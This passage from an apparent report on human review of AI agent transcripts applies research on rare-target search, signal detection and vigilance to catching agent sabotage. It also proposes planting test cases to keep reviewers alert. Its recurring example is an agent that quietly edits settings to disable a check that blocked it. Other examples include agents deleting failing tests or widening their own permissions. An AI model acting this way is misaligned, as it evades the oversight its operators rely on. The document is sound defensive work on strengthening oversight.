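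In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, prevalence affected how long people took to answer "no target", but not how long they took to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the idea that people quit early, reporting that they look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Searching less for rare things is often reasonable, and Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives the example of not putting much energy into looking for lions in Minneapolis.

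A reviewer with a low quitting threshold might stop reading the invoice transcript at step 30 and miss the settings edit at step 37. A reviewer with a strict decision criterion might read the edit, find it slightly odd, and pass it because slightly odd steps have nearly always turned out harmless.

People differ a great deal in how long they keep searching. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017), 141 students looked for a letter T among two dozen similar shapes. When only 10% of the displays contained a T, students who took longer to give up were generally more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Students who searched well when half the displays contained a T also tended to search well at 10% (a correlation of 0.67). If the same holds for reading logs, an employer could test prospective reviewers on a small batch with many anomalies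 instead of thousands of ordinary transcripts.

It is less clear that making the same person search longer would help. Peltier and Becker report that Wolfe and colleagues tried slowing people's responses without success, but Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which enforced delays reduced the shift in criterion. A minimum reading time for each transcript therefore has only weak support.

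People may also miss rare targets because they get used to answering "no" and press the button before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff found that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Peltier and Becker report that other researchers could not replicate this, so an undo button in a review tool would probably recover few misses.

### Why caution looks like accuracy

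Signal detection theory, the standard model of detection, shows exactly what a stricter criterion does. It treats each transcript as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of misbehavior. Some harmless transcripts look more suspicious than others, and so do some bad ones, but the bad ones look more suspicious on average. In the most common version of the model, which Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, the evidence for each group follows a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide. The reviewer reports every transcript whose evidence exceeds the criterion. This gives two formulas:

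hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so zero is neutral and a positive number means the reviewer is more cautious about reporting. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

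The table shows what happens to a reviewer with a d′ of 2 when 2% of transcripts are bad.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Verdicts that are correct | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 96.8% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 98.2% | 71% |
| Never reports | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | No reports |

The first two rows show the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts as percentages. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer misses far more bad transcripts, but overall accuracy rises by almost 13 percentage points and the reviewer's reports are about three times as likely to be correct. A manager who sees only the last two figures would think the reviewer had improved.

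The criterion that produces the most correct verdicts is the point at which a transcript is equally likely to be bad or harmless, given the evidence. That point is c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% prevalence and a d′ of 2, c is about 1.95, which gives a hit rate of 17%. A reviewer who simply wants to be right as often as possible should therefore miss about five out of six bad transcripts.

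That is a poor way to look for sabotage, since a miss may do far more harm than an unnecessary check. If a miss is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is lower by ln(k)/d′. At 2% prevalence, a criterion of 1 is best when a miss is about 7 times as harmful, and a neutral criterion is best when it is 49 times as harmful. Reviewers can't work out the best criterion unless someone tells them how the organisation weighs the two errors. Evans and colleagues note that people are usually wise to doubt that they have seen a flying saucer, and this everyday habit of doubting rare events will probably make reviewers too reluctant to flag sabotage.

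The formulas also suggest that caution explains only part of the mammography result. Radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If they had become more cautious but could still tell cancers from healthy cases equally well, they should have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic. They missed 30%, so they may also have searched less thoroughly there. But the clinic's false-alarm rate comes from only 50 healthy cases. A true rate of about 10% is barely compatible with the data, and at that rate caution could explain all of the extra misses.

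The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is often wrong. Sterchi and colleagues found that bags with prohibited items varied nearly twice as much as harmless bags in how suspicious they looked to professional airport screeners, probably because some items are much easier to recognise than others. Bad transcripts presumably vary a lot too, from deleted databases to one-line settings edits. If so, the additional cases a reviewer would miss by using a stricter criterion would mostly be subtle ones.

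Sterchi and colleagues also tested whether an instruction can make people more willing to reject bags. They told 31 screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed how often they rejected bags. The other 21 found 90% of the familiar prohibited items, up from 79%, and 71% of the unfamiliar ones, up from 58%. Their false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%, and they spent about 11 seconds on each harmless bag instead of 7. The equivalent rule for transcripts would be to pass a step only if the reviewer can say why the agent was entitled to take it. But half of the bags in this experiment contained a prohibited item, and people might stop following such a rule when nearly everything they check is harmless.

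### What the pooled experiments show

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set search at low prevalence, usually between 2% and 5%, against search at around 50%. The results fit the idea that people mainly become more cautious. On average, the criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.14. Sensitivity was lower by only 0.13, and the interval, from −0.11 to 0.37, included no change at all. (These are standardised effects. The 1.80 means that the shift was nearly twice the typical spread between participants, not that c rose by 1.80.)

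The sensitivity result doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity from early quitting. Most of these studies measured sensitivity with d′, which assumes that targets and harmless items vary equally. If targets vary more, as they did in Sterchi and colleagues' baggage tasks, d′ rises when people become more reluctant to report a target, even if they get no better at telling the two apart. That rise could hide a real fall in sensitivity.

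Immediate feedback made people even more cautious: the shift in criterion was 0.97 larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right than when they received no feedback. Summaries at the end of each block of images had no reliable effect, but the data on them came from a single publication. Expertise made no significant difference, so hiring experienced reviewers seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself. The type of image also made no significant difference, although too few experiments used simple shapes for a reliable comparison.

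The average of 1.80 is probably somewhat too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers don't publish weak results, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that met their criteria. They think real differences between tasks explain the larger shifts. Either way, the average is large enough that the true effect is unlikely to be zero. Few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%, which is a bigger problem for transcript review because the most serious kinds of misbehavior may be that rare.

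### When rarity makes people report more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Likewise, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening.

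Their third task was more like transcript review because participants had to apply a vague standard to written cases, much as a reviewer must decide whether an agent's summary exaggerates what the agent did. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged proposals for scientific studies. According to Scientific American, the researchers prepared hundreds of mock proposals, which independent raters had confirmed to range from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. The Harvard Gazette (2018) reported that participants began to reject innocuous proposals when the researchers reduced the number of unethical ones.

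Lyu and colleagues found that feedback largely determines which of the two effects occurs. They had people judge whether dots were blue or purple, with and without feedback, and in each condition cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are answering "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and loosen their standard. They suggest that people with feedback become stricter because they learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms, which happens because most of the dots are now purple. People who had the feedback condition first stayed somewhat stricter after the feedback stopped, and in a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, they then did not widen the category.

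In more realistic tasks, removing feedback usually weakens or removes the extra caution without clearly reversing it. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judging skin lesions showed only a weak widening that could have been due to chance. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for people watching for road hazards and for experts and novices identifying cancerous blood cells. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners showed neither effect without feedback.

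Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that people doing a search task sometimes broadened what they counted as a target when targets were less common. Participants looked for a T among Ls in sets where either 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. With feedback, they missed a larger share of targets in the 20% sets. Without feedback, they missed about the same share in both but raised more false alarms in the 20% sets. Even 20% is probably far higher than the rate of misbehavior in the transcripts people review.

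The evidence is mixed, because the meta-analysis implies that people also become more cautious without feedback. If the average shift across all the experiments was 1.80, and feedback added 0.97, then the shift without feedback should have been at least about 0.8. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study also missed more cancers in the clinic, where nobody told them after each mammogram whether they had been right, but they knew that cancer is rare in screening. People's beliefs about prevalence may matter more than feedback, which is only one way of forming those beliefs.

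### What to expect from transcript reviewers

Transcript reviewers seldom learn whether they were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, notes that nobody would need a human screener if the true answer were available. The feedback that reviewers do get is lopsided, so their categories may not widen as the lack of feedback might suggest. Someone who reports the invoice agent's edit may hear the next day that the password file contained only test data, while someone who passes the edit hears nothing, whether or not the password was real. At 2% prevalence, about nine in ten reports from the neutral reviewer in the table would be false alarms. If colleagues check every report and pass on the result, nearly all the feedback will push the reviewer to report less.

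The cautious pattern therefore seems more likely among people who read ordinary transcripts to look for severe misbehavior. They know or soon learn that most transcripts are harmless, and a long log gives them many chances to stop early. This judgment rests on indirect evidence because, according to Lyu and colleagues, the effects of delayed or partial feedback are unknown.

Widening seems more likely in flag review, especially if reviewers score borderline cases one at a time and never learn the outcomes. If a company's agents improve and the filter sends fewer serious cases, reviewers might start to escalate harmless retries that they would have dismissed a year earlier. This could help them catch some mild anomalies, but it would waste time and make the company's records misleading, since the number of reported problems could stay level while the agents' behavior improved. In Lyu and colleagues'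 control experiments, showing people examples of the category did not noticeably change the effect, so a reference sheet may not prevent the drift. Having reviewers judge some of last year's transcripts again, without seeing the old verdicts, would at least reveal it.

None of these experiments used agent transcripts. A direct test would give reviewers the same bad transcripts at 2% and at 50% prevalence, and would vary whether they were told about all their errors, only their false alarms, or none. To include 50 bad transcripts at 2% prevalence, researchers would need 2,500 transcripts, which would take one reviewer about 4,300 hours to read at the 103 minutes per transcript that SHADE-Arena's annotators averaged. Short excerpts would take much less time, but people have little reason to give up early on a five-step excerpt, so the experiment would measure changes in the decision criterion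 and largely miss changes in the quitting threshold.

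## Whether planted test cases keep reviewers alert

If reviewers miss anomalies partly because they rarely see them, an organisation can plant known cases among the real ones. Psychologists call these planted cases probes. Airports have inserted images of bombs and guns into X-ray scans of passengers' bags for at least two decades, so probes, unlike most remedies for the low-prevalence effect, have been used outside the laboratory.

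### How to plant a case

Suppose a company wants its reviewers to meet more cases like the invoice run. It could proceed as follows.

1. Someone outside the review team takes a harmless transcript and rewrites part of it so that the agent switches off a check that had blocked it. They also correct any later step that would give the change away, such as a printout of the old settings file.
2. They put the transcript in a reviewer's ordinary queue and note it on a private list.
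3. The reviewer gives a verdict as usual. The company records the verdict and the step the reviewer pointed to, because someone who reports the transcript for an unrelated oddity has still missed the planted one.
4. The reviewer then learns that the case was planted and sees the altered step.
5. The company removes the case from its real work. Nobody investigates the agent, and the case doesn't count in the company's figures on misbehavior.

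Which cases to plant depends on the purpose. To measure how much reviewers miss, a company needs many cases that are about as hard to spot as real misbehavior, but it doesn't have to reveal the answers. To train reviewers, it has to reveal the answers and choose kinds of misbehavior they don't yet recognise. To make reviewers expect to find something, it has to plant cases often enough that anomalies seem more common. Revealing the answers also tells reviewers what they missed, which ordinary feedback almost never does.

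### Do probes help people find the real thing?

The best recent evidence comes from a simple letter search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a T among similar-looking Ls. Each student searched one set of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. Each also searched a set of 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 extra ones, and saw the right answer after each extra display. For 50 students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered through the set. For the other 52, the extra displays came in one batch halfway through, and half of them contained a T.

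Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the set included probes, and scattering the probes worked about as well as batching them. Students also took slightly longer to decide that a display had no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8). In two later experiments with scattered probes, the overall hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, but students still missed about a quarter of the targets.

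False alarms stayed very rare and did not rise significantly. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes improved sensitivity and did not just make students readier to answer "yes". This evidence is weak because there were so few false alarms. Under the standard model of detection, a student whose hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4% purely by becoming less cautious would raise their false-alarm rate from 1% to only about 1.5%, an increase the experiments could easily have missed.

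An earlier experiment on simulated baggage did find more false alarms. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together. Peltier and Becker report that only one, inserting bursts of common targets with feedback, raised the hit rate for rare targets. Chen and Howe (2016) describe the set-up in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Interspersed with these were ten bursts of 40 bags, half with a target, and people got feedback only during the bursts. They no longer missed a larger share of targets in the 2% bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without stayed about the same.

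Two later studies used bursts with professionals, one with people who screen cell samples for cervical cancer and the other with newly trained airport screeners. According to Chen and Howe, people in both studies became less cautious and their sensitivity improved. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases, which is a reason to scatter planted cases through the work.

The disagreement over false alarms may arise because some targets are easier than others to recognise when people look straight at them. A T is easy to tell from an L, so a student who becomes readier to say "yes" will still raise few false alarms. Many odd steps in a transcript remain ambiguous after a second look, so a reviewer who becomes readier to flag them could raise more.

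### Catch trials compared with a second reader

Chen and Howe's own experiments show how much this ambiguity can matter. At a breast-screening service in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe began by asking whether the second radiologist's time would be better spent on planted cases.

Chen and Howe's participants, mostly students, searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people read each image, as in Victoria. In the other, one person did the first reading, and the time saved went to extra images, called catch trials, that always contained a target. Catch trials made up about two in five of the images each person saw and raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the catch trials, since a clinic could hardly deceive its radiologists. In both arrangements,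 other people then checked some of the first readers' answers.

When Chen and Howe used Ts as targets, catch trials probably raised the hit rate, and there was weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe then switched to fuzzy-edged ovals, representing malignant tumors, among sharp-edged ovals, representing benign ones. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled to around 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. They concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

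This conflicts with the 2026 result less than it seems to. Becker and colleagues compared the same people with and without planted cases, which were added to their ordinary work. Chen and Howe kept the workload constant, so planted cases had to do better than a second reader, a much harder test. Their experiments were also small, with 14 first readers in each. The comparison by Becker and colleagues deserves more weight for a company that has one reviewer per transcript and is considering adding planted cases. Chen and Howe's result counts against replacing one of two existing reviewers with planted cases.

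Transcripts are probably more like the ovals than the letters, because a reviewer can look straight at the invoice agent's settings edit and still not know whether to report it. Planted cases would probably increase false alarms in transcript review, so a company that uses them should plan for the extra checking.

### Probes help with what they resemble

In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had 160 students look for either a T or an O, and varied how often each letter appeared in the probes. The hit rate for a letter in the ordinary displays rose more when that letter appeared more often in the probes. When every probe contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one.

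Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, suggests that the probes helped by changing where students looked first. When most of the probes contained an O, students began each search with the round shapes, and when most contained a T, they began with the angular ones. As a result, the share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They didn't look at more shapes before giving up, though, and they were no better at recognising a target after looking at it. In the other three experiments, students took longer to give up when there were probes, so more thorough searching may sometimes contribute.

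The fourth experiment tested whether probes help even without feedback. Of 81 students, about half got feedback on the probes. The rest got none and couldn't tell the probes from ordinary displays. Probes helped both groups find the letter that appeared in most of the probes. Students who got feedback had a higher hit rate overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but their advantage was not reliably larger in the set with probes than in the set without, where nobody got feedback, so it may have come from differences between the groups rather than from the feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a missed probe can't make targets seem more common unless the person learns that they missed it.

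Feedback on planted cases differs from feedback on every case. *When experience does not promote expertise*, the study of fake IDs, found no support for feedback as a remedy for the low-prevalence effect. But it gave feedback on every trial, and when targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Peltier and Becker describe a study that used false feedback, telling people they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly cleared. Hits rose, but so did false alarms. Planted cases let an organisation draw attention to misses without lying to its staff.

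A probe can help without being an exact copy of the real target. The bursts in 2007 helped even though they used different guns and knives from those in the ordinary bags. In another of the 2007 experiments, which Chen and Howe summarise, people found a rare tool more often when a different tool was common. But including a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

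### Fake bombs at real airports

Airports plant test cases using a system called threat image projection, or TIP. The software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. *Threat Image Projection*, a page by TSA, the US airport security agency, lists three purposes for the planted images: to keep officers attentive, evaluate them and shape their training.

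There is good evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. TIP scores predicted how screeners did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study had found a modest correlation (0.31) in one data set and none in another.

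A reliable score takes a lot of planted images. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners missed at least a tenth of them. (If everyone catches nearly everything, the small differences that remain are mostly luck.) Reliability rose with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

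new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of images divided by the old number. By this formula, it would take about 170 images to reach a reliability of 0.8, which Buser and colleagues regard as the minimum when a score affects someone's job, and about 390 to reach 0.9. An airport screener sees that many during ordinary work. At the pace of SHADE-Arena's annotators, a transcript reviewer would need more than 170 hours to read even 100 planted transcripts. Scoring a whole team is much more practical. If ten reviewers read ten planted transcripts each, the team's hit rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

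It is less clear that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and US data on TIP performance are secret, so outsiders can't easily check. GAO, the US government's auditor, also found that individual airports were not sending complete TIP results to the agency's national database, which limited their use in training.

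Some of the planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and 34% showed either a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of packed bags (8%). The same researchers then tested 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to detect, but removing such images would have raised the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

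### Paying reviewers and showing them where they have looked

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Some laboratory evidence supports rewards. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had online volunteers search for three targets, some rarer than others, and earn points toward a £25 lottery. Volunteers missed fewer of the rare targets when finding them earned extra points than when all targets earned the same, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Other studies of reward have found conflicting results.

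A company can pay for correct reports only if it knows which reports are correct. If it pays for finding planted cases, reviewers have a reason to look for signs that a case was planted, such as inconsistent timestamps. If it pays only for reports on real cases that a colleague confirms, reviewers have a reason not to report doubtful ones. A small bonus for finding planted cases seems safer, but only if they are hard to tell from real ones.

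Showing people which parts of an image they have already examined has mostly failed to help them find targets, even though many misses happen because nobody looked. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, tried this with *Where's Waldo?* pictures, only 10% of which contained Waldo. In their first experiment, a gray layer covered the picture and cleared wherever the person looked. People with this display found Waldo 75.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% without it. In the second, parts of the picture turned gray after the person had looked at them, and the hit rate fell from 65.9% to 53.4%. A version that uncovered the picture automatically also made people worse, and neither of the eye-tracking versions helped with Ts and Ls. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across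 six more experiments. One showed an improvement, but it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a single change.

These results are a reason to expect little from transcript viewers that mark steps as read. Peltier and Becker suspect that graying out parts of the picture discouraged people from looking at them again, and reviewers often need to reread steps. The invoice agent's blocked commit, for example, only becomes important once the reviewer has seen the settings edit. A list of steps the reviewer never opened is a more modest aid and seems less likely to do harm.

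### What to plant in agent transcripts

AI companies already plant cases to measure detection, such as the dangerous prompt Anthropic showed its testers and the synthetic attacks used on automated monitors. A company could put similar attacks in its human reviewers' queues, but would have to decide how many and what kind.

The detection formulas from the previous section give a rough estimate of how much the number of planted cases matters. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 real transcripts are bad, and that a reviewer with a d′ of 2 chooses the criterion that maximizes correct verdicts across all the transcripts they read, including planted ones. The table compares three rates of planted cases: zero, a rate close to that at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, and the rate in Becker and colleagues' first experiment.

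| Planted transcripts per 1,000 real ones | Share of all transcripts read that are bad | Real anomalies caught, out of 20 | Harmless transcripts wrongly reported, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 5% | 6 | 6 |
| 200 | 18% | 12 | 40 |

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the planted cases resemble the real ones and that reviewers adjust fully to how common anomalies now seem. All of the improvement in the table comes from reviewers using a lower criterion for flagging transcripts, so false alarms also increase. Reading 200 extra transcripts would take about 340 hours at the pace of SHADE-Arena's annotators. Planting anomalies in transcripts that reviewers have to read anyway, as airports do with bags, would take less time, although someone would have to review the original version of the altered part.

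The kind of planted case matters at least as much. The easiest sabotage to plant is crude, such as an agent that deletes a database or sends passwords to an unknown server. Reviewers who see a few of these every week may learn to scan for deletion commands and unfamiliar addresses. They would do well on the next planted cases, and the company would conclude that they were alert. But they would still miss the invoice agent's edit, which involves neither. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that airports use a large library of planted items that represents what screeners need to detect, and the same advice seems right for transcript review.

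This worry applies most directly to reviewers who skim transcripts, because the probes in the eye-tracking experiment changed where people looked first. A reviewer who reads every step in order will reach step 37 anyway but may not recognise the edit as a problem, and the probes did not help students recognise what they were already looking at. Seeing the answer to a planted case might still help transcript reviewers, because they can learn why a step was wrong, whereas the students searching for letters already knew what a T looked like.

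A company could plant many versions of one general pattern, such as an agent getting around something that blocked it. The agent might delete a failing test, give itself wider permissions, or turn off a warning. Becker and colleagues think that varied probes from one category might help people find other members of that category, but they say this needs testing. The company could test it by leaving one version, such as the ignored folder, out of the regular probes and planting it in a few transcripts before the program starts and in a few others some months later, without revealing the answers. If reviewers caught it no more often the second time, they would have learned to recognize only the specific examples in the regular probes.

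## Long logs, tiring sessions and reviewer rotation

Planted cases add to what reviewers have to read, and many reviewers are already overloaded. The primary task may be difficult, as when a reviewer has to work out whether a rounding rule is right for several currencies at once. The log may be long, or the reviewer may have been reading logs for hours. Each of these could contribute to a missed settings edit, but they need different remedies, since a break doesn't make the rounding rule any simpler or the log any shorter.

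### Difficult primary tasks

The more attention a task takes, the less likely people are to notice something unexpected. *Blinded by the load*, a review of research on attention, describes an experiment in which people tracked letters moving around a screen. When the letters moved slowly, 71% of people noticed an unexpected cross, compared with 32% when the letters moved faster. Cartwright-Finch and Lavie found similar effects when they made other visual tasks harder.

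Some people with the harder task may have seen the cross and forgotten it by the time the experimenters asked. Forgetting misbehavior would be nearly as bad as not noticing it for a transcript reviewer, who can't report what they don't remember.

There is less pooled evidence than one might expect on whether lower mental load reduces inattentional blindness. Ekelund and colleagues write that there is ample evidence that it does, but this is their reading of other people's experiments. Their own meta-analysis pooled studies of expertise and found little difference between experts and novices. They suspect that expertise doesn't help because experts can do a task better without finding it less demanding. A senior engineer may check the rounding fix more thoroughly than a junior one and still have no more attention to spare for the settings file.

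The finding may not carry over to transcript review, because following fast-moving letters strains people differently than checking financial arithmetic does, and a reviewer can pause while checking arithmetic. If it does carry over, a pass to look for anomalies is most useful for the transcripts that are hardest to grade.

### Where in the log the anomaly falls

Length matters partly because people pay less attention to whatever comes later. *First Come First Served* analyzed 219,476 pull requests on GitHub, which lists changed files in alphabetical order. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change and the number of people commenting. Comments are a rough measure, though, because an active review is not necessarily an effective one, as a later paper, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), points out.

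The experiment in *First Come First Served* measured effectiveness directly. Participants reviewed five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. About half saw those two files in the opposite order.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one level of customer | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
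| A missing command in the shipping costs | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the second bug could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet 73% said the discount bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so asking reviewers whether their attention dropped toward the end of a log probably won't reveal much.

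The five files totaled only about 250 lines, so this drop occurred without a long session. It may have happened because reviewers' working memory, which holds the details a person is currently using, filled up as they read. *First Come First Served* cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding "delocalized" defects, which involve several separate pieces of code. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other defects. The invoice agent's edit is also delocalized, because it looks suspicious only alongside earlier steps.

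Participants who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug, but in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, slower developers found the password flaw more often. Total reading time is therefore a poor measure of review quality, although a manager could still suspect that a two-minute review of a 58-step log was rushed.

In code review, a company could counter the effect of position by shuffling the files. Shuffling a log is harder because a step often makes sense only after the steps before it, whereas the researchers deliberately kept the first and last files independent of each other. A transcript viewer could instead list the points where something blocked the agent, so that the reviewer can start an anomaly pass there while their attention is fresh.

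### Why reverted changes don't count missed sabotage

Agents also produce more work for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

This is reassuring about ordinary breakage, although reverting the same share of twice as many pull requests still means twice as many reverted changes. It is very little evidence about sabotage, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to that change. The invoice agent's pull request would almost certainly not be reverted, because the rounding fix works and the skipped folder causes no visible trouble. If a real password leaked from that folder a year later, the team would probably replace the password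 and repair the settings without undoing the rounding fix.

Sabotage is also too rare to change the total number of reverts much. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests and reverts 300 of them for ordinary reasons. If missed sabotage rises from 5 cases to 20, and the company discovers and reverts one case in five, total reverts rise only from 301 to 304, so a fourfold increase in missed sabotage would look like random variation.

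*Does Order Matter?* measures quality by later bug fixes. This measure includes problems that a team repairs without reverting anything, but it too leaves out problems that nobody ever found. Planted cases are a much better way to tell whether faster review has led to more misses.

### From Mackworth's clock to the transcript

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement, the tendency to miss more the longer one keeps watch. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a report on wartime radar operators who detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a special clock for two hours. Its hand moved in regular jumps, and they had to report the rare occasions when it jumped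 twice as far. They did worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time.

There are three main explanations for why people get worse at monitoring over time. In resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so people should do worst when events come quickly. In underload theory, the cause is boredom, so people should do worst when little is happening. In Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, people save effort without meaning to. They search less and become more willing to answer "nothing here", so they should have fewer hits, fewer false alarms and faster decisions.

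Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose something close to this third explanation, using the two thresholds that Wolfe and Van Wert had proposed for rare targets. They suggest that as a session goes on, people give up searching sooner and demand more evidence before reporting. If they are right, long sessions and rare anomalies both make reviewers search less and report less readily.

Experiments on searching X-ray images mostly fit the effort-saving account. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task* (Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, 2007), certified screeners inspected images for four hours or until they had seen 1,000. Hits and false alarms both declined, while sensitivity stayed about the same. In *Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search* (Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues), the 695 participants got faster and answered "absent" more often as the experiments progressed.

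Reading a finished transcript is like watching Mackworth's clock in some ways. Important events are rare, routine ones look alike, and the reviewer has to compare each step with their memory of what the agent was allowed to do. In laboratory vigilance tasks, performance declines more over time when people have to compare events with a remembered standard, or when events come quickly.

An observer who looked away from the clock at the wrong moment missed the jump for good, but someone reviewing a transcript can slow down, scroll back or take a break. This protects reviewers less than it seems to, because people scroll back only when they realize their attention has lapsed. Supervising an agent live is more like watching the clock, because new steps push the old ones off the screen.

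### Baggage screeners by the minute

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they take a break or move to another position. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that this limit probably comes from vigilance experiments, not research on baggage screening. They tested longer sessions for four months at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others kept to about 20.

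The two groups found almost the same share of planted threats (85.5% and 85.7%). Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners were working through bags quickly. Screeners averaged about seven bags a minute, by a rough calculation from the paper's figures. They also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as time went on. Boredom doesn't explain these results well, since bored screeners should have done worst when few bags were coming, and depleted attention doesn't explain why screeners sped up.

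The result probably makes long sessions look somewhat better than they are. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the data from the last part of the hour may overrepresent people who were still coping. A company would benefit from the same self-selection if it let reviewers stop early, but not if it set fixed hour-long shifts.

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had far more data, covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 planted images. They did find a decline within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes, but it was small. Converting their statistical model into hit rates, we get a drop of roughly one percentage point over a session. The decline was somewhat steeper at a fast pace. Screeners found slightly more threats in a quiet room away from the passengers,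 but their hit rate fell just as much during a session there.

The table also includes a simulation with professional screeners, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), and an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarize.

| Study | Session | Hit rate over time | Hit rate over time at a fast pace |
|---|---|---|---|
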